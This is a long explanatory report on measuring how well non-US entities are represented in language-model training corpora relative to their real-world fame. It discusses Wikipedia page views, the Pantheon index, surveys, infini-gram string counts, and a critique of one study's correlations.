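# How well non-US people, places and institutions are represented in language model training data relative to their real-world visibility

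## What does it mean for non-US entities to be underrepresented?

Large language models learn about the world mostly from web text, which covers some countries far more than others. The concern is that non-US people, places and institutions are underrepresented, meaning that they make up a smaller share of this text than their real-world prominence warrants. A model might then learn less about a Peruvian city than about an equally famous American one. It might also misjudge which names its users already know, or assume that a user in Lima is in Ohio.

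A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes how models are usually trained. Developers first train the model to make these predictions on a very large, general body of text, called the pretraining corpus. They then post-train it on narrower material, such as example answers to questions.

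Much of the raw text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that copies web pages and gives the copies away. Its October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages. Developers filter these copies heavily and add other material. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gives the make-up of one finished corpus. Of its 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% came from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, and 0.04% from a separate Wikipedia and Wikibooks source. The institute kept only web pages that contained English text.

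Training adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly whenever it fails to predict the next word. A fact that appears in ten thousand documents therefore produces ten thousand small corrections in the same direction, while corrections from unrelated text can cancel those from a fact that appears only twice. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of work on rarely mentioned facts, adds that the model can often do well on average by guessing something generic. It gives the example of a person born in eighteenth-century France, for whom "peasant" is a safe prediction. Most named things in the world are in this long tail of rare mentions. The mechanism affects a rarely mentioned town in Nebraska as much as one in Niger. Nationality matters only if the towns of one country get more text than equally well-known towns elsewhere.

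### Which entities are American?

In this literature, an entity is a particular named thing, such as Lake Titicaca, the University of Nairobi, a novelist, a film or a brand of phone. To compare American entities with the rest, researchers have to assign each one to a country. Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos (2021) did this in *Dataset Geography* using Wikidata, a free database of facts about named things. They assigned people by place of birth, place of death and citizenship, places by the country they lie in, and organisations by location or headquarters.

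These rules can assign an entity to more than one country. Albert Einstein, who was born in Ulm and died in Princeton, is assigned to both Germany and the United States. Nicolaus Copernicus was a citizen of the Kingdom of Poland, which Faisal and colleagues' method does not match to any modern state, so he counts as Polish only because the towns where he was born and died are now in Poland.

How emigrants are classified matters a good deal, because so many famous scientists, actors and company founders moved to the United States. Elon Musk, one of the most talked-about people on the web, counts as South African by birthplace but as American, among other nationalities, by citizenship. Companies are just as hard to classify. Medtronic, a maker of medical devices, has its legal headquarters in Dublin and its operational headquarters in Minneapolis, and a news story about Toyota's factory in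 Kentucky is a mention of a Japanese firm. Films and products need a separate rule, and *The Lord of the Rings* would be hard to classify under any rule, because a New Zealander shot it in New Zealand with an American studio's money.

No rule for assigning people to countries is clearly right, but a study can limit the effect of its choice by applying the same rule to its count of mentions and its measure of fame. If Musk is counted as South African in both, he raises South Africa's share of each, and the comparison between the two shares changes less than either share does.

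### Why a raw count settles nothing

A US president should appear in more text than the mayor of a Moldovan village, because more people want to know about the president. If a million times as many people do, then a million times as many mentions is proportionate. The gap in mentions alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the mayor is underrepresented.

Whether a country seems underrepresented also depends on what its mentions are divided by. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts the names of 215 countries and territories in the corpus behind OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. China appeared 441 million times, France 211.5 million, Brazil 67.3 million and Luxembourg 6.8 million. Luxembourg has the fewest mentions of the four but the most per inhabitant, with about ten, compared with three for France and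 roughly a third of a mention for both Brazil and China. Dividing by area changes the comparison again, because France has three times Brazil's mentions but about a fifteenth of its land. Neither population nor area is the same as fame.

Counting country names can also miss text about a country's people and places, because such text may not name the country. Even when the country is named, its people may not appear. In LAION-400M, a large collection of web images with captions, about 1.78 million captions name China, more than any other country, but only 23% of the images with those captions show a person, according to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025). The same audit found that countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia had too few images relative to their populations.

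### The representation ratio

A fair comparison needs two quantities for each entity, exposure and visibility. Exposure is the number of times the entity occurs in the training data under any of its names, including alternative spellings. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) measured exposure this way for 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. Visibility is how widely people know the entity or look it up. The paper compared exposure with views of each entity's Wikipedia page. Surveys could also measure visibility, and the choice of measure can change the result of the comparison.

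The representation ratio puts the two together for a group of entities:

representation ratio = the group's share of exposure ÷ the group's share of visibility

A ratio of 1 means the group gets text in proportion to its visibility, and a ratio below 1 means it is underrepresented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American entities receive 60% of all mentions in a corpus and 40% of all page views.

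| Group (invented figures) | Share of mentions | Share of page views | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| All other countries | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |

In this example, American entities have 2.25 times as many mentions per page view as foreign ones (1.5 divided by 0.67). Because shares must add up to 100%, the foreign ratio is below 1 whenever the American ratio is above 1.

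The second row can also combine regions with very different ratios. Suppose, with the same invented totals, that western Europe accounts for 25 of the 40 percentage points of mentions and 20 of the 60 points of page views. Its ratio is 1.25, so it is overrepresented too. The remaining non-US countries have 15% of the mentions and 40% of the page views, a ratio of 0.38. The overall non-US ratio of 0.67 is not close to either group's. Real corpora may well have a similar split, with France or Britain well covered and Chad hardly at all, and a study that reports only an American share and a foreign share would miss it.

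The ratio is also limited because it compares shares, while a model learns from actual amounts of text. A world-famous footballer with a ratio of 0.67 may still have millions of mentions, which is plenty to learn from, while an obscure county official with a ratio of 1.5 may have six. If underrepresentation does harm, it probably mostly affects entities that have little text to begin with.

### Language, opinion and accuracy are separate matters

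The dominance of English does not prove that the data are American. English is the content language of 49.5% of websites, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), and Common Crawl describes English as overrepresented in its archive. But an English page can be about anywhere, and India has some 270 million English speakers and Nigeria about 125 million.

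Datasets in the same language can differ widely in which countries they cover. Faisal and colleagues linked entities to countries in several sets of English questions that researchers use to test question-answering systems. Natural Questions, which came from real Google searches, had no entities from 49 countries, while the English part of TyDi QA had none from 113, partly because Natural Questions is so much larger. Text in an African language can also be mostly about other places. In one collection of Swahili text, only about 17% of the entities had a connection to the main Swahili-speaking countries.

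*AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) also concludes, from a catalogue of 13,462 records of language-research datasets, that coverage of a language does not imply coverage of the countries where people speak it. Spanish data, for example, may represent Spain and a few Latin American countries but leave out the rest. The paper also distinguishes the country a dataset is about from the country that produced it. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to judge, institutions abroad had produced most of the datasets about the country. This distinction also applies to pretraining corpora, but the percentages do not, because the catalogue covers research datasets.

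China is one of the most-mentioned countries in the OLMo 2 corpus by raw count, but the opinions about China in training text can still tilt a model's answers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 extra pretraining on Chinese news articles that the government had scripted. After 6,400 of these articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and from the same dates had a weaker effect, so more coverage of China cannot by itself explain the difference. The representation ratio does not measure this effect, because it counts a hostile sentence and a flattering one as one mention each.

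Finally, accuracy is a property of a model's output. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) asked 20 models for 11 World Bank statistics about each country and found that the average error differed widely between countries. Scarce text about a country could cause such errors, but so could abundant text with outdated or conflicting figures.

A model can also produce fewer facts about obscure entities without being much less accurate about them. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested how many recorded facts a model could produce about 600 entities, using the number of Wikidata statements about each entity as a rough measure of popularity. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the facts for the least popular group and 39% for the most popular, but the share of its statements that were correct rose only from 76% to 79%. DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, did worse on both measures for less popular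 entities.

### From web text to assumptions about users

The concern about non-US entities is that what people write on the web affects how much text about each entity survives into the training data, which affects what the model learns and, in turn, what it assumes about the user. Researchers can measure an entity's presence in the training data directly when a developer publishes its corpus, and they can measure a model's behaviour by questioning it. The causal links are harder to establish, and many studies infer them from correlations.

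Mozafari and colleagues asked the larger of two Olmo models which of two entities was more popular. Its rankings correlated with the entities' exposure in the training data at 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Wikipedia page views correlated with exposure at 0.76. The model's rankings thus followed its training data closely, but famous entities also get written about more, and a correlation cannot fully separate the effect of exposure from that of real-world fame.

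Chan and colleagues came closer to showing a cause by changing the training data. They trained small models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick the country that had appeared more often in their data, in this case France, which is wrong. When the researchers evened out how often each country appeared, the tendency became much weaker. This is good evidence that exposure can affect how models answer, though only for a narrow kind of question. The tendency also faded as training went on, but didn't disappear.

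The last link concerns two kinds of assumption. Assumed familiarity is a model's implicit assumption that the user already knows an entity, which shows in what the model does and doesn't explain. A model that writes "harira (a rich lentil soup)" has added a gloss, treating the soup as something the reader may not know. The default country is the one whose laws, prices or holidays a model supplies when a user asks about something like "the minimum wage" without naming a country.

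Neither assumption necessarily follows from what a model knows. A model that knows Moroccan cooking well could still explain what harira is to someone in Casablanca, who probably already knows. Post-training may shape both assumptions, since the people who write and rate example answers have their own sense of what needs explaining.

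## How is real-world visibility measured?

Nobody counts how many people have heard of Lake Titicaca, so researchers who want to know whether it gets its fair share of text need a proxy for fame, such as Wikipedia readership, web searches, opinion surveys or even population. These proxies often give different results, sometimes different enough to change the conclusion.

### Wikipedia page views

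The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, publishes the number of daily page views for each article, which researchers add up. Page views are free, cover entities of every kind, and can be totalled and expressed as shares, which the representation ratio requires. Mozafari and colleagues used views from July 2015 to the end of 2024, when their models' training text ended. They excluded later views because a place such as Greenland can become much better known after that date.

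The main weakness of using Wikipedia page views to measure visibility is that Wikipedia's readers are not a representative sample of the world. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026) report in *Wikipedia at 25* that the English edition received 49% of all views over the past decade, while the Japanese edition came second with 7%. Mandarin and Hindi are the most spoken languages after English, but their editions rank eighth and 25th by views. China has blocked Wikipedia since April 2019, so page views barely reflect a Chinese actor's fame at home.

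Views of English articles reflect interest from outside the US as well as within it. The most-read English article of June 2020 was about Sushant Singh Rajput, an Indian actor, with 12.9 million views, and the Cricket World Cup came first in October and November 2023. A study that counts only English views will therefore capture a good deal of fame in India, but probably much less of the fame of people whose admirers read in Portuguese or Vietnamese.

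Some Wikipedia page views have little to do with fame. Seets and colleagues left out Cleopatra because Google's voice assistant had used her name as an example query, which inflated her count. News also causes huge spikes, so a count over a few months can reflect recent events more than lasting fame. The article on the American activist Charlie Kirk got nearly 15 million views on the day of his killing in September 2025, compared with 5.2 million in its whole history before that.

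Recent counts are also harder to compare because readership is falling faster in some languages than in others. Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, followed 5,000 important articles in eight languages and found that views had fallen least in English since January 2021 and by more than half in Spanish and Portuguese. A Brazilian writer could therefore seem to lose visibility relative to an American one without becoming any less famous. The effect on people and places may be smaller than those totals suggest, because views of articles about them fell much less than views of articles about mathematics or technology.

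### Where the readers are

Ordinary Wikipedia page-view counts do not show which country a reader is in. Since June 2023, the Wikimedia Foundation has also published daily counts by country. *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees* (Adeleye, Berghel and colleagues, 2023) describes these counts. A researcher could use them to split the views of Rajput's English article between India and the United States, and so measure fame in each country separately.

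The method leaves out some detail to protect readers' privacy. Each device marks the first ten different pages it opens in a day, and the foundation counts only those marked views. It then adds random noise to each count, with a standard deviation of about 18 views, and deletes any result below 90. It also excludes countries that it considers dangerous for journalists or internet freedom.

The cut-off of 90 views a day matters most for small countries. The United States has about 100 times as many people as Uruguay. If people in both countries were equally interested in a subject and used Wikipedia equally often, an article about it with 5,000 American views a day would have about 50 Uruguayan ones, too few to appear in the data. The cut-offs for older data are higher, at 450 views a day for most of 2017 to 2023 and 3,500 before that.

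An older alternative, dating from 2021, covers every view but rounds each daily count up to the next 100 and omits counts of 1,000 or fewer. Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025) note in *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* that the foundation still publishes both releases. The older one is useless for obscure pages, but for an article with more than 1,000 American views a day, subtracting the American figure from the worldwide total gives the rest of the world's views to within about 100.

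### Language editions and the Pantheon index

Another measure is the number of Wikipedia language editions that have an article on a person. Yu, Ronen and colleagues (2015) used this count in *Pantheon 1.0, a manually verified dataset of globally famous biographies* to separate global from local fame. Of 997,276 people with a Wikipedia article, they kept the 11,341 who had one in more than 25 languages. This threshold included Charles Darwin but excluded a former mayor of Sacramento.

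This measure tends to exclude celebrities who are famous mostly in the United States. The dataset has over 1,000 soccer players but only one American football player, O.J. Simpson, who is also famous for reasons other than football. Tom Brady, one of the sport's biggest stars, did not meet the threshold.

Edition counts are also easy to inflate, because a two-line article that nobody reads counts as much as a long and popular one. The Wikipedia edition in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has the second-most articles, thanks largely to a program that writes them automatically. In late 2024, the subject with articles in the most languages was David Woodard, a little-known American artist and composer. Grnrchst, a Wikipedia editor, counted 335 articles about Woodard in *The article in the most languages* (2025) and concluded that all but a handful came from a self-promotion campaign.

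Yu and colleagues were aware that a bare count is crude, and they also built a Historical Popularity Index:

HPI = ln(L) + ln(L\*) + log₄(A) + ln(v) − ln(CV)

Here L is the number of language editions, A is the number of years from the person's birth to 2013, and v is page views outside the English edition. CV measures how unsteady the views are, so a brief burst of attention lowers the score. L\* is the effective number of editions, which depends on how evenly the views are spread. With 30 editions, L\* is 30 if they all have the same number of views, but about 2 if one has 90% of the views and the other 29 share the rest equally.

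The index reduces the advantage of English speakers, but it measures lasting historical importance more than present fame. Anyone born less than 70 years before 2013 loses a further (70 − A)/7 points, where A is the number of years from their birth to 2013. For the Argentine footballer Lionel Messi, born in 1987, the penalty is about 6.3 points, equivalent to dividing his non-English page views by more than 500. Because the index adds up logarithms, its scores cannot sensibly be summed into a country's share of world fame. A study could use it to match American and foreign people of similar standing, but not to calculate a representation ratio directly.

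Yu and colleagues checked both measures against sporting records. Among top tennis players, achievements and gender together explained 63% of the variation in the index but only 34% of the variation in edition counts. For Olympic swimmers, the figures were 50% for the index and 74% for edition counts. These results are encouraging, but sporting success doesn't directly measure how well known someone is, and all the athletes compared were already fairly famous.

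### Searches, surveys and population

Search volume captures interest from people who never open Wikipedia. Google Trends, a free tool, scores interest in a name from 0 to 100 and compares countries. But the scores are relative to a peak rather than search counts, so comparing thousands of entities requires a common reference term. Coverage of China is also limited because the country blocks Google. And because people search for things they are curious about, search volume may underrepresent things they already know well.

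The most direct method is to ask people whether they recognise a name. This is expensive, so surveys cover few names, and many ask for opinions instead. For Gallup International's *Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu Approval Rating in 58 Country Survey* (2026), pollsters asked 57,864 people whether they viewed Netanyahu favourably. The share who did not know or did not answer was 1% in Iran, 6% in Kenya, 26% in the United States and 56% in Peru.

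Many Americans who gave no opinion of Netanyahu probably knew his name but had no view of him or did not want to share one. If everyone who gave no opinion had never heard of him, he would be better known in Kenya than in the United States. The survey also left out China, Brazil and Nigeria, so it would have missed a large part of the world however the question was worded.

Population is easy to look up and covers everyone, but it doesn't measure fame, since a country can have many people and few world-famous ones. The number of English speakers suits an English corpus better, since it approximates how many people could have written or read the text. Compared with page views in local languages, it gives India and Nigeria much more weight and Brazil much less.

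### Asking a language model who is famous

Because surveys are so scarce, one blogger used a language model to estimate what a survey would find. *Who is the most famous person in history?* (2026) generated 100,000 random human lives with realistic birthplaces, birth years and ages at death. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then estimated how likely the people in 2,355 of those lives were to have recognised various historical figures.

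An estimated 86% of people alive today recognize the name of Jesus, compared with 81% for the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, 74% for Donald Trump and 57% for Isaac Newton. Pantheon, a Wikipedia-based index of historical importance, has ranked Newton above Jesus, according to Nautilus, so it evidently measures something other than name recognition.

Two of the estimates were checked against the 2025 Gallup International survey. This meant treating "don't know" as non-recognition, extending the results to countries outside the survey and adjusting for children. The survey-based figures were 71% for Trump and 69% for Vladimir Putin, against the model's 74% for each.

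That is close, but the check is weaker than it looks. Gallup Pakistan's *How is Donald Trump viewed around the world?* (2026) reports that only 8% of respondents gave no opinion of Trump, which would put recognition at 92%. The lower figure of 71% depends on the author's assumptions about children and missing countries, so the comparison is partly between two estimates. Trump and Putin are also easy cases. The author expects the largest errors for people known in only part of the world, and recognition of a Peruvian novelist would be much harder to estimate than that of either president.

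A model's estimates of fame are a questionable baseline for measuring underrepresentation because the model learns who is famous largely from its training text. Mozafari and colleagues found that, among the entities with the fewest mentions, the larger Olmo model's popularity rankings correlated with exposure at 0.31, compared with 0.10 for page views. Neither correlation is strong, but a model that treats rare mentions as a sign of obscurity will underestimate the fame of entities that the text underrepresents. Dividing mentions by the model's estimate of fame would then give a ratio close to 1 even if the text was badly skewed. GPT-5.2 may do somewhat better when it reasons about a particular person's religion and schooling, but its knowledge of those also comes from text.

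### Wikipedia is also training data

Page views have a milder form of the same problem. Developers train models on Wikipedia and also use its readership to judge whether the training text is balanced. If people in a country have little presence online, they write fewer web pages about their own celebrities and also read fewer Wikipedia articles about them. The shortage of training text is then harder to detect by comparing it with page views, because both are low.

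A measure that undercounts the fame of non-US entities makes the gap in representation look too small. In the earlier invented example, American entities had 60% of mentions and 40% of page views. Suppose their true share of world fame was only 30%, because page views undercount everyone else. The ratio of mentions to fame for non-US entities would then be 0.57 (40 divided by 70) instead of the measured 0.67. American entities would have 3.5 times as many mentions as non-US entities for the same amount of fame, instead of 2.25 times.

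Wikipedia's content is geographically uneven. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Geographically Uneven Coverage of Wikipedia* mapped 3.3 million articles with geographic coordinates, in 44 languages, as of November 2012. Slightly more than half were about places, events and people within a circle containing about 2.5% of the world's land. The New Statesman (2014) reported that Europe and North America together accounted for 84% of articles with coordinates, and that Antarctica had more of them than any country in Africa.

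Wikipedia's editors are even more concentrated geographically. All of Africa made slightly fewer edits than the Netherlands in 2014, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. Recruiting more African editors might not fully solve this, because editors in low-income countries wrote more often about richer, better-connected places than about their own, according to the University of Oxford's *Study maps how the world view is 'shaped by Wikipedia editors'*.

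Databases of facts have similar gaps. The Oxford Internet Institute found that the United States had over 45% of the place names in Freebase, a now-closed database that supplied Google's search results, but less than 5% of the world's population. China had under 1% of the place names, far fewer than Massachusetts. These figures are more than a decade old, but similar imbalances persist. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) reports that people of Western European and North American nationalities appear in Wikidata at 5.5 times their proportionate number, and people of Global South nationalities at 0.27 times.

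This affects studies that use Wikidata to choose or rank their entities. Mozafari and colleagues drew their entities from it at random, so a Nigerian musician with no entry could not be in the sample. *Beyond Questions* ranked entities by their number of Wikidata statements, which depends on how active Wikidata's editors have been as well as on fame.

However, uneven content does not translate directly into uneven page views. Antarctica's thousands of articles probably have few readers, so they add little to total page views. Page views mismeasure visibility mainly where an article is missing or too thin to be worth reading, or where the people who know an entity don't use Wikipedia. The error probably favours American entities on the whole, but a map of articles doesn't show how large the error is.

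### How the choice can reverse a verdict

How visible a person appears can depend heavily on the measure used. Among people born between 1900 and 1950, the Brazilian singer and television presenter Hebe Camargo had articles in the most Wikipedia language editions, ahead of Elvis Presley and Muhammad Ali, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Database for Individuals Who Have Transcended Linguistic, Temporal, and Geographic Boundaries* (2015). Pantheon's index instead ranked Che Guevara first, possibly because many of Camargo's articles had few readers.

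Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a corpus mentions Presley 20 times as often as Camargo. Camargo is badly underrepresented if visibility is measured by language editions, because she has articles in more of them than he does. But if Presley's article has 40 times as many page views as hers, she has twice as many mentions per view and is overrepresented compared with him. Measuring visibility with a survey in Brazil alone might well make her underrepresented again.

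The same can happen to whole countries. The table below keeps the invented 60% American share of mentions and changes only the measure of visibility. The page-view shares are also invented, but the other two measures use rough real figures.

| Yardstick | US share of yardstick | US ratio | Non-US ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views by readers in the US | 75% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Page views worldwide | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
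| English speakers | 20% | 3 | 0.5 |
| Population | 4% | 15 | 0.42 |

Relative to Wikipedia page views from American readers, American entities have too little text, because those readers mostly look up American things. That would be the right comparison for a model that only Americans used, but worldwide page views are a better starting point for a model used in many countries, preferably alongside a measure that does not depend on Wikipedia.

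## How are mentions counted, and do the counts track fame?

Researchers can count how often a model's training text mentions Lake Titicaca only if they have that text, and most developers keep theirs private. *All Entities are Not Created Equal* (Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues, 2024) used the number of Google results for each entity as a substitute. The more results an entity had, the more readily models filled in its name when the researchers blanked it out of a sentence. The rank correlation was 0.88 for Google's BERT and 0.87 for Llama. But Google also lists pages that a developer may have filtered out of the training text, so an actual count requires a published corpus, such as the ones behind the OLMo models.

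### Counting a string in trillions of tokens

Reading through a whole corpus for every name would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built an index that makes the search almost instant. It uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. Suppose that the whole corpus is "Lima is in Peru and Lima is in Ohio". Sorted alphabetically, the list looks like this:

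| Place in list | Position in corpus | Text from that position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | and Lima is in Ohio |
| 2 | 8 | in Ohio |
| 3 | 3 | in Peru and Lima is in Ohio |
| 4 | 7 | is in Ohio |
| 5 | 2 | is in Peru and Lima is in Ohio |
| 6 | 6 | Lima is in Ohio |
| 7 | 1 | Lima is in Peru and Lima is in Ohio |
| 8 | 9 | Ohio |
| 9 | 4 | Peru and Lima is in Ohio |

All occurrences of a string are next to each other in the list, so the program can count them by finding only the first and last. For "Lima", these are in places 6 and 7, so the count is two. The program finds each by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues report an average of less than 20 milliseconds per count. The index for a corpus of that size takes up about 10 terabytes, and one powerful computer can build it in two days.

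The string "University of Washington" occurs 2,349,754 times in RedPajama, an open corpus, according to the *API Endpoint* page of the documentation for Infini-gram, a tool that counts strings in corpora. A newer version, Infini-gram mini, covers whole Common Crawl releases, and its *API Endpoint* page reports 893,632 occurrences of the same string in one release from 2025. Researchers can therefore count names in the raw web text as well as in the filtered corpora that developers make from it.

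These counts are usually minimums, because the index finds only exact matches. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, counted sentences from famous novels and noted that a copy with a curly quotation mark or a different line break doesn't match. A count of zero may also just mean that the index was offline, so Nik Khah started every batch with the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice* and rejected the batch if their count was zero.

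The index can also produce false matches because it compares tokens, the pieces into which a tokenizer divides text. Tokenizers tend to keep common words whole and split rarer ones. If a tokenizer splits "Nigeria" into "Niger" and "ia", every mention of Nigeria also counts as a mention of Niger.

Copied text can also inflate a count. The captions in CC12M, a collection of captioned web images, refer to Iceland more often than to any other country. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) suggests that repeated content or a quirk of the collection process may be responsible. A model trains on every copy that survives filtering, but it probably learns much less about Iceland from a thousand copies of one hotel advert than from a thousand different articles.

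### From strings to entities

The example counts "Lima" twice, but only one of those mentions refers to the capital of Peru. Counting entities rather than strings requires a list of each entity's names and a way to handle names it shares with other entities.

Chan and colleagues added up the counts for different names for the same entity, such as "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S." Wikidata lists such aliases for many entities, but many of these aliases also refer to other things. "Buffalo" can mean a city in New York, its American football team or an animal.

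*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilae-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately name searches find mentions of an entity. The team searched English Wikipedia for 1,000 entities, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the passages they found were about the right one. Searching for the main name alone, with matching capital letters, gave passages that were right at least 84% of the time. Adding Wikidata aliases and ignoring capitals reduced this to as little as 27%. Adding aliases also made the results worse when the treatment of capitals stayed the same.

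Software that uses context is much more accurate. Gottesman and colleagues combined Wikipedia's own links with programs that identify which "Buffalo" a sentence means and what "the team" refers to. More than 97% of the resulting passages were correct. But processing Wikipedia's 3.6 billion tokens took eight high-end chips five days. At that rate, the 7.4 trillion tokens that Mozafari and colleagues searched would take about 28 years. Checking a random sample of the matches for each name would take less computing. If 30% of the sampled matches for "Lima" are about Peru's capital, then 30% of the full count is a reasonable estimate of the city's mentions.

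Mozafari and colleagues instead removed ambiguous aliases before counting. They gave GPT-4.1 each entity's aliases and asked which ones referred only to that entity. This was meant to exclude names such as "us" for the United States, which would also match the pronoun. They describe this check only for aliases, so false matches may remain for entities whose main name is ambiguous. The check also depends on GPT-4.1 detecting that a name is shared. It probably can for Michael Jordan, the name of both the basketball player and a famous computer scientist, but it may not for two Peruvian mayors with the same name.

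The index can also be limited to counting "Lima" where "Peru" appears within 100 tokens. This would exclude most text about Lima, Ohio, but also articles that don't mention Peru nearby because the writer assumes readers know where Lima is. When a name has more than 50,000 matches, the tool estimates the combined count from a sample, and the estimate can wrongly be zero.

Finally, researchers have to avoid counting the same mention twice. Every "Gabriel García Márquez" contains "García Márquez", so if the full name appears 600 times and the shorter one 1,000 times, the total is 1,000, not 1,600. Mozafari and colleagues report that infini-gram prevents double counting. Its documentation explains how to search for several names at once but not how it treats overlapping names, so it would be safer to remove any alias that contains a shorter one on the list.

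### Errors that affect non-US names

Spelling differences probably cause more counting errors for foreign names than for American ones. Names from languages with other alphabets often have several English spellings. Ukraine's president appears as Zelensky, Zelenskyy and Zelenskiy, and Libya's former dictator as Gaddafi, Qaddafi and Kadafi. Accents cause the same problem, because "São Paulo" and "Sao Paulo" are different strings. If the list of search terms omits a common spelling, the count will be too low.

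Wikidata fills only some of these gaps. As of August 2026, 42.3% of the people in it had an English alias and 8.2% had a Mandarin one, according to *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*. *ParaNames 1.0* (2024) points out that each entity can have only one main label per language, even when several transliterations are in use. Bosnian, for example, is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters but has a single label for each entity.

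Some labels are also wrong or in the wrong script. *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2023) found that the Spanish label for the French footballer Olivier Giroud was "Oliver Giroud". *Mining Wikidata for Name Resources for African Languages* (2021) found that 84.8% of the labels for people in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia written in the Ge'ez script, were in Latin letters only. A search of Tigrinya text for those labels would find very little. These problems hardly affect counts in an English corpus like Olmo 3's, but they could badly distort counts in a multilingual one.

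Shared surnames are harder to count. News articles usually give a person's full name once and the surname after that. "Obama" nearly always means someone from one family, so a count can include those later mentions. Researchers have to leave out surname-only mentions of "Kim" and "Nguyen", because millions of people have each name. The same is true of "Smith" and "Johnson", so the comparison between countries depends on how common shared surnames are in each.

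A mention count for the Brazilian footballer known as Hulk could be far too high or far too low. Counting "Hulk" includes decades of writing about the comic-book character, but excluding it leaves only his full name, Givanildo Vieira de Sousa, which few articles use.

False matches can also make foreign places look better covered than they are. American settlers named many towns after older ones abroad, so the counts for Athens and Cambridge include text about the towns of the same name in Georgia and Massachusetts. The count for the country of Georgia also includes text about the American state. Missed spellings have the opposite effect, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

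### How closely do mentions follow page views?

Mozafari and colleagues compared mentions with page views. They indexed all the text used to train two models, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B. They then drew random samples from Wikidata of 5,000 each of people, places, organisations, artworks and products. From each type they kept the 200 entities with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most, for a total of 2,000.

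The researchers added up each entity's Wikipedia page views and also asked the two models how popular the entity was. In one prompt, they asked for a score from 0 to 1,000 and averaged three answers. In the other, they asked which of two entities was more popular, with a short reason, and took the majority of three answers.

They turned these pairwise judgments into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity a strength. An entity with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in three out of four comparisons. The comparisons took about 4.8 million prompts. Comparing all 5,000 entities of each type would have taken about 750 million, so they kept only 400 of each.

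The table shows how well each measure's ranking matched the ranking by mentions, averaged over the five types.

| Rank correlation with mentions | All entities | 200 least mentioned | 200 most mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Scores, 7B model | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| Scores, 32B model | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Pairwise judgments, 7B model | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
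| Pairwise judgments, 32B model | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

Page views correlated with mentions most strongly for places (0.826) and people (0.820) and least for products (0.688). But among the least-mentioned people and places, there was almost no correlation (0.003 and −0.022).

The paper concludes that mentions are a good proxy for real-world popularity, that models' judgments of popularity follow mentions more closely than they follow page views, and that page views become unreliable for rare entities. The evidence for all three conclusions is weaker than it looks in the table.

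### The effect of keeping only the extremes

The correlations for all entities are high partly because the study included only the most-mentioned and least-mentioned entities. If page views separated the 200 most-mentioned entities from the 200 least-mentioned ones but did not predict the order within either group, the rank correlation would still be 0.75, almost exactly what the study found.

Leaving out the middle can raise a correlation a lot. If the logarithms of mentions and page views followed bell curves and had an ordinary correlation of 0.5 across all 5,000 entities, keeping only the top and bottom 4% would raise it to about 0.78. The correlation for a full sample is unknown, but it is probably well below 0.755. It would be fairly easy to find out, because only the pairwise judgments required a prohibitive number of prompts. Collecting page views for the other 4,600 entities of each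 type requires no prompts.

The 0.10 correlation for rare entities is hard to interpret for a different reason. These entities all have few mentions, so missing one spelling of a name can change their order. The low correlation shows that page views and mentions rank these entities differently, but either measure could be the unreliable one. This matters particularly for foreign entities, because a moderately famous person whose name has many spellings could be placed in the rare group by mistake.

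### Do the models follow exposure or fame?

To show that a model's judgments follow mentions more closely than page views, a study has to correlate the judgments with both. The paper reports only the judgments' correlation with mentions. It compares that correlation with the one between page views and mentions, which doesn't involve the model.

The published figures leave the missing one almost completely open. If two measures correlate with mentions at r₁ and r₂, their correlation with each other must lie within this range:

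r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

The larger model's pairwise judgments have a correlation of 0.795 with mentions, and page views have a correlation of 0.755 with mentions. Given those two figures, the correlation between the judgments and page views could be anywhere from 0.20 to almost 1, so the judgments could match page views better than they match mentions. Mozafari and colleagues say they have released their processed data, so it should be possible to calculate this correlation.

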